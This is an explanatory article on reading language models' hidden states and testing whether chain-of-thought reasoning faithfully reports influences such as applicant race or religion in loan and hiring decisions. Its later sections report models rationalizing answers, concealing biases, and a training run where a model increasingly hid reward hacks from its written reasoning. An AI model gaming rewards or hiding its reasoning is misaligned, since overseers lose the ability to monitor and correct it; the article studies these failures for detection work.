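# Reading AI Models' Hidden States for Undisclosed Reasoning and Bias: What the Evidence Can Establish

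## What hidden states are, and four claims one can make about them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. Producing an answer takes billions of arithmetic operations. Their intermediate results are long lists of numbers called hidden states, which users never see. The field of interpretability studies these internals. One of its practical aims is to detect influences on a decision that the model's text leaves out, such as an applicant's race in a loan decision that the text attributes to income alone.

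Whether hidden states can support such a finding depends on what the finding claims. "The model's internals contain information about race" is a much weaker claim than "the model denied this applicant because of race," but researchers sometimes offer evidence for the first as if it supported the second.

### One loan application, layer by layer

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, wrote a prompt that tells a language model it is an expert mortgage underwriter. The prompt lists an applicant's name, credit score, income, requested loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, and asks for one letter, A to approve or B to deny. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model whose internals anyone can download and inspect. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer.

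Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a starting vector, its embedding, which the model looks up in a table. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this case. A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the running vector; neither replaces it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all layers communicate. At token position $t$, after layer $\ell$, its value is

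$$h_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding and $a_t^{(k)}$ and $m_t^{(k)}$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$ added. A hidden state, or activation, is this vector at one layer and one token position. A 150-token application in a 48-layer model therefore produces 7,200 hidden states, each of them thousands of numbers long.

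Attention works only backward, so a hidden state can reflect only the tokens up to its own position. In the loan prompt, the name comes before the credit score, so the hidden states over the name cannot reflect the credit score. Tripathy and Buckmann studied the hidden states at the last position because it can draw on everything before it. At the first layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B and counted the application as approved if A scored higher. A smaller gap between the two scores means a closer decision.

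### Directions and the difference of means

To find concepts such as race or income in a hidden state, researchers look for directions, which are lines in the space along which a concept varies. No single number in the state stands for such a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match and get exactly the same behavior, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. The search for directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states for concepts such as sentiment, grammatical number and harmfulness: each corresponds approximately to a direction in the residual stream, with positive values where the concept is present and negative values for its opposite. This remains a hypothesis, and some concepts may need several directions at once.

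The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one group's average from another's. Tripathy and Buckmann made 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one version has a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name. For each layer they computed

$$\mu^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,B}^{(\ell)} - h_{i,W}^{(\ell)}\right),$$

the average difference between the two last-token hidden states over all $N$ pairs. What the two versions share, such as the credit score, largely cancels in the subtraction. With unmatched applicants it would not: if the Black-named applicants in the sample also had lower incomes, the resulting direction would mix race with income.

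Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe the difference of means as the standard method, but their own version averages over all token positions and rescales each coordinate by its standard deviation. So "race direction" can refer to different vectors in different studies. A direction is also specific to a layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked difference-of-means directions through the layers in which a concept takes shape. The cosine between the directions at the first and last of those layers averaged 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

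Reading a hidden state means computing something from it, such as its projection onto a direction, while the model runs as usual. Intervening means changing the hidden state partway through the run, for example by adding a multiple of a direction, and letting the remaining layers run on the changed vector.

### Bias, unfairness and faithful reasoning

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave models real mortgage applications in two versions, one with a minority neighborhood and one with a matched White neighborhood. Across 1,690 such pairs in the Hispanic group in California, Llama-3.1-8B showed a clear bias, denying 64.9% of the minority versions and 56.2% of the White ones. Mistral-7B showed practically none, denying 38.8%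 and 38.5%.

Whether a bias is unfair is a further judgment about whether the attribute ought to matter. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. That is a bias, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is unfair. A preference for high credit scores would also be a bias in this sense, though no one would object to it. A difference in hidden states between Black-named and White-named applicants is not by itself a bias under this definition, which requires a shift in decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann use the word more broadly and write of "latent bias" inside a model whose decisions are even-handed.

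Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) starts from a 2020 definition by Jacovi and Goldberg and explains that a chain of thought can be unfaithful by stating things that played no part in the process or by omitting things that mattered causally. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard: a faithful explanation must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate. The paper grants that an incomplete account can still be informative. How persuasive an explanation is doesn't show whether it is faithful. A loan denial that cites a high loan-to-value ratio may be accurate about the application and still be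 unfaithful, if the applicant's name changed the decision.

### Four claims about one denial

Take an application with a Black-associated name. The model denies it and writes that the loan-to-value ratio is too high. A researcher projects the last-token hidden state onto the race direction and gets a large value. Four claims are now in play:

1. Encoded: the hidden state contains information about the race that the name suggests.
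2. Used: the model's decisions depend on that information, so that changing it changes decisions across a set of applications.
3. Decisive here: without that information, the model would have approved this application.
4. Tested: someone has checked the explanation "the model denied this application because of race" on cases that could have refuted it.

The distinction between encoded and used information also appears in philosophy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a 2023 proposal by Harding that sets separate criteria for representation: a pattern of activity must carry information about something, and the system must use that information to perform its task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar ordering from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The questions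 are whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing it would have made a difference in a particular case. Evidence that answers one of these questions is not enough to answer the next.

### From encoded to used

In the loosest sense, hidden states always encode the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely end in different last-token hidden states. Hidden states vary so smoothly with the model's weights that two given prompts can share one only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and random initialization followed by ordinary training has zero probability of landing in that set. The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one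 layer. It tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed state matches the observed one. On GPT-2, a small model, it reconstructed 100 prompts without an error.

Because the hidden state always contains the name and the county, the claim is informative only if a simple rule can recover the attribute from applications outside its training data, and can do so better than a suitable control. The control matters in the loan example because the applications use only 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names. A classifier that had seen all 30 in training could score perfectly by recognizing each name, even if the hidden state contained no general notion of race. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a related problem in searching hidden states for the path a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds. A decoder could find the answer by identifying the chosen path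 and eliminating it. A failed search also proves little, because it shows only that one method found nothing on one set of inputs.

A model can also encode information without using it. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Attention may copy the name to the last position along with everything else, and the later layers need not respond to it. Elazar and colleagues demonstrated the difference between encoding and use in 2021 by deleting a property from hidden states and measuring the change in behavior. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found that how accurately a classifier could read a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

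Evidence of use therefore requires an intervention, and the size of the intervention matters. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 White-named applications that the model had approved and added the race difference to the hidden state. At the highest strength, in layers 18 to 24, nearly all the approvals became denials, which shows that the later layers respond to that direction. But the highest strength was forty times the average difference between the groups. That difference is about 1% of the size of a hidden state at layer 24, so the intervention added roughly 40% of the hidden state's size. At its natural size, the difference had almost no net effect. The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones.

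Joshi and colleagues would call the direction a control handle. Someone can use it to change the model's output, but that doesn't show that the model's own computation uses it. Better evidence would come from removing the naturally occurring difference and comparing the effect with that of removing random directions, a control that Elazar and colleagues used. The direction that detects a concept best can also differ from the one that changes the output most. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that they differed for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models tested, with the disturbance to unrelated text held fixed.

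### From one decision to a tested explanation

An average effect across many applications is weak evidence about any single one. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one sentence about religious affiliation made Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, approve minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 loan applications. The sentence could have made no difference to the great majority of those applications and still produced that average. An average near zero can also hide individual effects. Tripathy and Buckmann measured nearly equal approval rates, but the name changed the outcome in 22 of 1,500 pairs. Of these, 12 favored the White-named version and 10 the Black-named one, so they almost canceled out in the average.

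To show that something was decisive, a researcher has to rerun the same application with only that thing changed. This is possible with software but not with a human loan officer, though it is hard to change only one thing. A different name may also suggest a different age or social class, so if the decision reverses, the name mattered, but race is only one possible reason. If the application was close to the threshold, almost any small change might have reversed the decision. If the credit score alone would have led to a denial, removing the race information changes nothing, even if that information also pushed toward denial. Joshi and colleagues point out that even when intervening on a component is sufficient to change an output, this does not show that the component was necessary for it, because other pathways may produce the same result.

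An explanation has to be tested on cases other than the one that suggested it. If race explains the denial, then swapping one Black-associated name for another should rarely change the decision, and swapping in a White-associated name should change it more often. The explanation should also predict which other denials would reverse. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability research often skips such tests. In the ten papers they audited, they found no full test that could have falsified the causal claim, and only three partial ones. They chose the papers by hand, so the count can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. In one of their cases, Makelov and colleagues changed a hidden state along the direction that supposedly controlled a behavior, and the behavior changed as expected. But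 a change along a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran checks that could have gone against them. When they built the difference from pairs of names within one racial group, it was much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, which counts against the idea that any change of name would have the same effect. Another check gave a less clear result. If the model simply used race information against Black applicants, pushing the hidden states of denied Black-named applications toward the White average should have reversed many of the denials, but it reversed few.

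## Behavioral tests that expose what written reasoning leaves out

In a counterfactual test, the tester writes two versions of an input, such as an application, that differ in only one attribute. The altered version stands in for what would have happened had the attribute been different. The tester compares the model's decisions and checks whether its written reasoning indicates that the attribute mattered. If changing the attribute shifts decisions across many inputs and the reasoning rarely cites it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decisions. The test requires no access to hidden states, so anyone who can send prompts can run it, even on commercial models whose internals are secret.

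Turpin and colleagues applied the idea to chains of thought in 2023. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts, they reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the order of the options.

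Later tests used more obvious cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt and measured how often models that adopted the answer acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

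In all these experiments the researchers planted the cue, so they knew what to look for. A real loan application contains dozens of details that might sway a model, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### An automated search for unmentioned biases

Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline that draws up its own list. It looks for what they call unverbalized biases, which they define through pairs of inputs. For a concept $c$, such as formal tone, let $x_c^+$ be a version of input $x$ that strengthens the concept and $x_c^-$ a version that weakens or removes it. Let $M(x)$ be 1 if the model approves and 0 if it denies. The pairs that matter are those in which the decision flips:

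$$D^+ = \{x : M(x_c^+) = 1,\ M(x_c^-) = 0\}, \qquad D^- = \{x : M(x_c^+) = 0,\ M(x_c^-) = 1\}.$$

The concept counts as a bias if $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ in size by more than chance would explain. It counts as unverbalized if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. The effect size is the difference between the two approval rates, which equals $(|D^+| - |D^-|)/N$ for $N$ pairs.

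The search starts by sorting the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and taking three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs and proposes concepts that might influence a decision. It isn't shown the decisions, so it can't tailor its proposals to patterns that arose by chance. o3 also writes instructions for adding each concept to an input, removing it, and recognizing it in a chain of thought. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rewrites the inputs to add or remove each concept. Another model judges whether the rewriting changed anything besides the concept. This check removed 42% of the candidates.

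To save money, the pipeline next drops any concept that the model under test cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. It tests the remaining concepts in stages, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the sample each time. At every stage, GPT-5-mini checks the reasoning in the flipped pairs and drops any concept that the reasoning cites too often. Merely repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it.

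McNemar's test then checks whether the flips go mostly in one direction. It excludes every application whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether the rest split about evenly, as tosses of a fair coin would. Tripathy and Buckmann found 12 flips in one direction and 10 in the other with the names they used, a difference that would not be statistically significant by this test.

Testing many concepts invites false alarms, since at the usual 5% level about one harmless concept in twenty would pass. The pipeline therefore divides 0.05 by the number of concepts under test, a procedure known as the Bonferroni correction. With 50 concepts, each would need a p-value below 0.001. Looking at the results repeatedly as the sample grows creates further chances for a fluke, so early stages have to meet a much stricter threshold:

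$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha'$ is the corrected threshold, $t_s$ the fraction of the inputs used so far, $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha'/2}$ the normal score that corresponds to $\alpha'$. In the example with 50 concepts, a result halfway through the data would need a p-value of about 0.000003 to stop the test early. The pipeline also abandons a concept once its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, the two stopping rules save about a third of the cost of testing everything on every input.

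### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. None is a current frontier model. Each model decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students.

| Task | Inputs | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
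| Hiring | 1,336 | Five models favored women | Five models favored Black-associated names | QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers |
| Loans | 2,500 | Five models favored women | Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favored minorities | Three models favored proficient English, two a formal tone |
| Admissions | 1,500 | Three models favored women | Four models favored minorities | None |

Most of the shifts were between 2 and 6 percentage points. The automation is meant to find results like the Spanish one, because the job description did not mention languages and no earlier study of these résumés had tested for a Spanish effect. Karvonen and Marks had already found the hiring effects of gender and race by hand.

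A single sentence about religious affiliation led Claude Sonnet 4 to favor minority-religion loan applicants by 3.7 points (p-value of about one in a million). In one published pair, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and neither response cited religion. Among all cases where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in 12.4%. The filter excluded religious affiliation for the other six models because their reasoning cited it too often.

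The 3.7-point shift is the net result of changes in both directions. Working backward from the p-value, roughly 350 applications must have changed outcome, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these changes may be noise, because each version got only one response, and a model that picks its words partly at random can reverse its decision on an identical prompt. The excess in one direction is still good evidence of a bias, but a single changed outcome is weak evidence that religion decided that case.

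Arcuschin and colleagues tested their pipeline by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases, secretly in some runs and openly in others. The pipeline detected 34 of 40 secret biases, all with the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. This is reassuring, though a bias the model was explicitly told to apply may be easier to detect than one it learned in training. On 100 real responses, GPT-5-mini agreed with human readers 84% of the time about whether the reasoning cited a concept. Its mistakes were more often seeing citations that the readers did not, so they hide true biases more often than they produce false ones. In five repeated runs on the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found a gender bias every time and an English-proficiency bias four times.

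The effect sizes deserve more caution. They may be overestimates, because a test that stops as soon as a result looks strong tends to select samples in which the effect happened to come out large. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because the strict thresholds suppress borderline detections. That suggests the pipeline misses some biases, but not that the reported ones are larger than measured.

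The biases also don't always run in the direction the table shows. Every gender effect in the table favored women and every race effect favored the minority group, but the mortgage study *Hidden in the Reasons* found that Llama-3.1-8B denied more applications from minority neighborhoods. That study used a different model and a different signal of race. Changing a name may also introduce other associations. For example, a female name on a software résumé may suggest an unusual career.

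### Mentioning a factor is not the same as admitting its influence

Under the paper's definition, dismissing a factor counts as verbalizing it. By that standard, Grok 4.1 Fast looks like the most transparent of the seven models. It had no unverbalized biases in university admissions, and it brought up one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of those mentions were denials that the concept mattered, as when Grok noted a loan applicant's heritage and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting."

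The filter removes cases in which a model writes that heritage plays no part but heritage still shifts its decisions, even though such text is more misleading than silence. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter triggers too readily on Grok and that the underlying biases still exist. The filter also misses cases in which a model cites a stand-in for the attribute, such as a hobby common in one group. Searching the reasoning for words can show that a factor goes unmentioned, but checking whether a mention is honest requires comparing what the text claims about the factor with how changing the factor affects the model's decisions.

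It is also unclear whether training models to reason makes them more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which mentioned them 7% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without the same reasoning training, and found the same number of unverbalized biases in both models' loan decisions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an explicit hint is a very different cue from an applicant's name.

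### Training that suppresses the mention

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its figures.

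During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run that did not put this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

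By the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained useful for catching individual cases but had become a poor measure of how often it hacked. Google could see the discrepancy because it could compare the written reasoning with a separate measure of behavior, as the bias tests do. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

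### Computation with no readable trace

In the cases so far, the model wrote out reasoning that omitted a factor. A model can also do useful computation while writing nothing meaningful. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer arithmetic questions with no written steps. In one condition, the answer came straight after the question. In the other, filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100 came between them. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any particular answer, but it provided extra token positions, each with its own hidden states, before the answer was due.

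With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the nested problems. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is less reliable, because the model's interface does not let researchers insert the filler themselves and selection effects may have inflated the figure. Several models gained nothing from counting. GPT-5.5 had little room to gain because it already multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.5% accuracy without filler or written steps. That takes a good deal of computation that a reader of its output would not see.

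Baherwani and colleagues found evidence that filler can help even when the model doesn't use it to work on the problem. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, they blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the question, and the filler still helped. Those positions therefore couldn't have held intermediate results. The filler may instead have helped by shifting positions or changing how attention was distributed.

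Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model pursue a second goal. A system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 44.5% of odd products with filler and 33.5% without it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not suffer. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules, which depended on remainders after division by 3 and 7. The odd-product rule was easier because a product is odd exactly when both factors are, which can be seen from their last digits. The researchers present the result as a capability and do not claim that a model could use filler to hide real misbehavior from a monitor.

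### Sham reasoning or nudged reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* classes cases like Turpin's as rationalization, meaning that the conclusion did not depend on the stated steps and the text is "actively misleading." The paper gives an architectural reason to expect this. A transformer computes along many paths in parallel, while a chain of thought presents one sequence of steps, so the text can cover only part of the computation. Other paths may also be enough to produce the answer by themselves. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12.

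The practical worry is that people rely on a model's written reasoning as an account of its computation. The paper used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% did this, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

The same experiments also have a milder interpretation. A chain of thought involves many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider a doubtful step. A hint or a name could tilt each of these slightly without ever being mentioned. The written steps would then be biased, but they would still be the reasoning that led to the answer. On this view, models fail to mention a hint mostly because mentioning it doesn't help solve the problem, so the omission need not be deceptive.

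One experiment gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain wrong answer. Researchers collected chains of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the professor. They cut each chain at successive sentences, pasted the opening portion into a prompt without the remark, and had the model finish it 100 times. In general, the longer the pasted portion, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. Similarly, when a model assesses résumés, a candidate's ethnicity and gender affect how often it writes that the person is too senior for the job, and how often it then adds that seniority has advantages.

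These results show that a hint can influence a model's answer through its written reasoning, but they don't quite rule out rationalization. If a model settled on the hinted answer at once and then wrote a persuasive case for it, that case would also sway a fresh run, and more of it would sway the run further. The results leave open whether the text helped produce the answer in the original run, when the hint was present, or only justified it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes one example in which Lindsey and colleagues examined a Claude model's internal computation. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and traced how it worked backward from 4 to a convenient intermediate value. Its written reasoning was therefore at least partly a rationalization. The paper also says that on hard problems, where a model cannot reach the answer without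 writing out steps, the text is more likely to contribute to the answer.

A nudge is harder for overseers to spot than a crude rationalization. In informal tests, even frontier models that could easily solve the underlying question often accepted the flawed reasoning. But a hidden motive that never enters the text can only act through what the model can work out without writing, which limits how elaborate a concealed plan can be. The arithmetic scores without written steps suggest that this limit is already fairly high for certain narrow tasks, and it will probably keep rising.

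### The internal route and the untested attribute

When a bias survives these tests, changing the attribute changes an applicant's odds, so the bias is real in the sense that matters most to them. The model must also be using the attribute, or something that came with it, because a detail with no effect on the computation could not shift the decisions. Researchers can establish this without first finding a direction for race or religion in the model's hidden states.

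The tests don't show how the sentence influences the decision. In the loan case, the sentence about religion might have raised the score for approval directly, with the remarks about debt written to fit. It might have changed the remarks about debt, which then determined the decision. Or Claude might have treated the sentence as a sign of community ties, with religion as such playing no part. All three would produce the same approvals. Pasting the reasoning from one version into the other would help separate the first two possibilities, but some commercial interfaces no longer allow it. Other evidence has to come from the model's internals, for instance from classifiers that detect a settled answer before the reasoning starts, or from interventions like those of Karvonen and Marks in hiring. The right fix depends on how the influence works, because removing information about religion just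 before the decision would be too late if it had already shaped the reasoning.

The tests also cannot detect bias from an attribute that nobody thought to vary. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues tests only the concepts that o3 proposes after reading 30 inputs, so it could miss a rare phrase that has a large effect but doesn't appear in those 30. It could also miss the effect of a combination of attributes, because it varies one concept at a time. And because the statistics depend on the difference between $D^+$ and $D^-$, it would miss a concept whose effects cancel out on average.

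## Classifiers that read answers and biases from hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain its answer before it starts to write. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the model's eventual answer, from a hidden state, without changing the model. Other probes predict whether a statement is a lie or which social group an applicant belongs to. A successful probe is evidence that the hidden state encodes the property, but not that the model uses it.

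### How a linear probe works

To predict the decisions of a loan model, a researcher would run several thousand applications through it and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position for each. The label is 1 if the model went on to approve the application and 0 if it denied it. A linear probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

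$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability the probe gives to the correct labels. The weights define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the hidden state lies along it. The difference-of-means method sets $w$ to the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, with no further fitting. For more than two classes, the probe has a separate set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

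The researcher then tests the probe on applications that were not in the training data. Accuracy can be misleading here, because if the model approves 95% of applications, a probe that always predicts approval will be right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%.

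### What the probe learns by itself

A hidden state contains enough information to reconstruct the whole prompt, so a flexible probe with enough training data could learn to compute almost anything from it. A high score might therefore reflect what the probe learned more than what the model had worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a verb. These assignments follow no rule of language, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

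Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was far better at memorizing arbitrary labels, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's internal layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

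*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that hidden states can't contain the information needed for a random task. They do contain the word's identity, which is all that determines its random label. The paper's probing method reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing.

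A control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run would succeed. Patches from early positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 28.4 AUROC points on Llama 3.1 8B and 26.3 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

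The loan study used 30 names, which a probe could memorize. As a control, researchers could split the names randomly into two groups of 15 and train a probe to tell the groups apart. A linear probe with thousands of weights could probably learn this split as easily as it learned race, so testing on names left out of training is a stronger check.

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) compared probes of a model's hidden states with a classifier given only the text. Both predicted whether the model's reasoning on a math problem would end in the right answer, before the model had written anything. On balanced data, the probes were right 60.0% to 76.4% of the time, and the text-only classifier, a small language model called BERT, was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time. The probes were more accurate by 1.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and dataset. Much of their accuracy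 above chance could therefore come from signs of difficulty in the wording of the problem.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from premises about the order of objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers built a difference-of-means probe from the hidden states at the final colon, using 500 questions per task. They tested it on 500 more by measuring the cosine between each new hidden state and the probe direction.

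For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 100.0% on anachronisms, 99.8% on social norms, 96.1% on sports and 77.8% on logic. Logic was the hardest task to predict for all five models, with AUROCs from 68.8% to 87.8%. These AUROCs are slightly optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model and task. Written reasoning also helped most on logic. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

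The probe may be detecting whether a case is true or false rather than what the model has decided. The models were usually right, so a direction that separates their "yes" answers from their "no" answers also roughly separates the true cases from the false ones. Cox and colleagues multiplied the probe directions by the unembedding matrix to see which words scored highest. Among many meaningless fragments, they found "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social norms. They concluded that the probes detect general concepts such as implausibility, from which the answer follows, rather than a specific representation of "my answer is A."

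To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. This reversed more than half of the answers. Random perpendicular directions of the same length reversed fewer, especially in the larger models. This comparison is needed because strong steering can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions would reverse about half its answers.

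Steering damaged much of the reasoning. GPT-5-mini classified 200 of the steered responses that ended in a wrong answer. In 108 of them, the text contained a false premise and the conclusion did not follow. Another 47 contained a false premise but reasoned consistently from it, for example by equating telling on people with whistleblowing. In 40, the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. One of these responses correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that statement implausible. These 40 are the best evidence that the direction can affect the answer without going through the written argument.

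The steering changed the hidden states while the model was writing but did not change the one at the colon. This shows that the direction can influence an answer as the model writes it, but not that the model had fixed its answer before it started.

A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests that the early answer is often provisional. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. On the anachronism task, this changed only 2% to 14% of the answers. When they instead inserted reasoning that contained an error pointing to the opposite answer, 52% to 78% changed. The models could evidently answer without the text, but they usually followed it when it contradicted their first answer. On the social norms task, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

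Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering. Its answers were much harder to predict, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 90%. Even there, steering had a negligible effect, so the experiment gave no evidence that the answer depended on the information the classifier read.

### Answers that form during the reasoning

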